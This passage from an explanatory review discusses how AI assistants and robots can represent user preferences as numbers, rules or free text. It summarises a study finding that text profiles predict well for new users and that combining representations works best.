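Numbers are also harder for users to check than words. Ruth can see that caffeine counts $-5$, but she may not know whether $-5$ is right. A position of 0.62 on TacStyle's scale means little to her unless she knows what the two ends are and sees the robot move. Decision trees and written rules are easier to inspect. Experts could check the trees made from the comments of people with paralysis. Several language models could also use CLIPR's written rules without further training.

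### The case for text

Many of the drawbacks of structure come from deciding in advance what to record. Text avoids this because a user can mention a reason, an exception or a comparison that no designer anticipated. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) argue in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* that text should be a main way of representing preferences, not just a stopgap for new users. Systems that learn preferences have long relied on rankings, ratings and simple interactions, such as viewing an item. But people form preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves. Ruth's five-star rating of a film doesn't show whether she liked the plot or the music, but a sentence from her can.

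They compare three representations of the same users:

- a matrix that records which users interacted with which items
- a free-text profile that describes each user's preferences
- a table of interpretable features that a language model derives from the text profile

Collaborative filtering, the standard way to use such a matrix, predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar histories. It has little data on new people, and for them predictions from the text profiles were substantially better. The text-based predictions remained competitive as the histories grew.

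The table preserved most of the predictive signal in the text. This suggests that structure needn't lose much, provided a language model builds it from what people have written rather than from a few ratings. But the table was derived from the text, so it added no information about the user. Its advantage is that a person can inspect it and a program can compute with it.

The study concerns predictions about items, which is a narrower problem than applying a preference to a new kind of task. The small part of the signal that the table lost could be noise, or it could include the reasons and exceptions that matter most when the task changes. The comparison also doesn't show that text is better than every structured record, because a matrix of interactions leaves out the reasons for a person's choices, and a record like HabitusMem's could include them.

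Simple combinations of all three representations gave the best predictions. Cruz and colleagues conclude that the representations complement one another, which makes sense if they fail in different cases. For example, a new user may have a profile but no history, while a long-standing user's recent behaviour may correct an outdated profile.

Several of the robot systems also combine text with structure. Peng and colleagues' robot turns a sentence about electronics into a list of objects, and Torne and colleagues' robot attaches numerical scores to labels that people wrote. Ruth's assistant could keep her words, "No caffeine after two, it stops me sleeping", and derive a time limit and a weight from them. The program would use the numbers to choose between iced coffee and herbal tea. When she plans lunch for guests, the language model could use the original sentence, which shows that the limit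 is about her own sleep. The assistant would have to keep the two versions consistent. If Ruth changed "two" to "four" in the text, it would also have to update the time limit.
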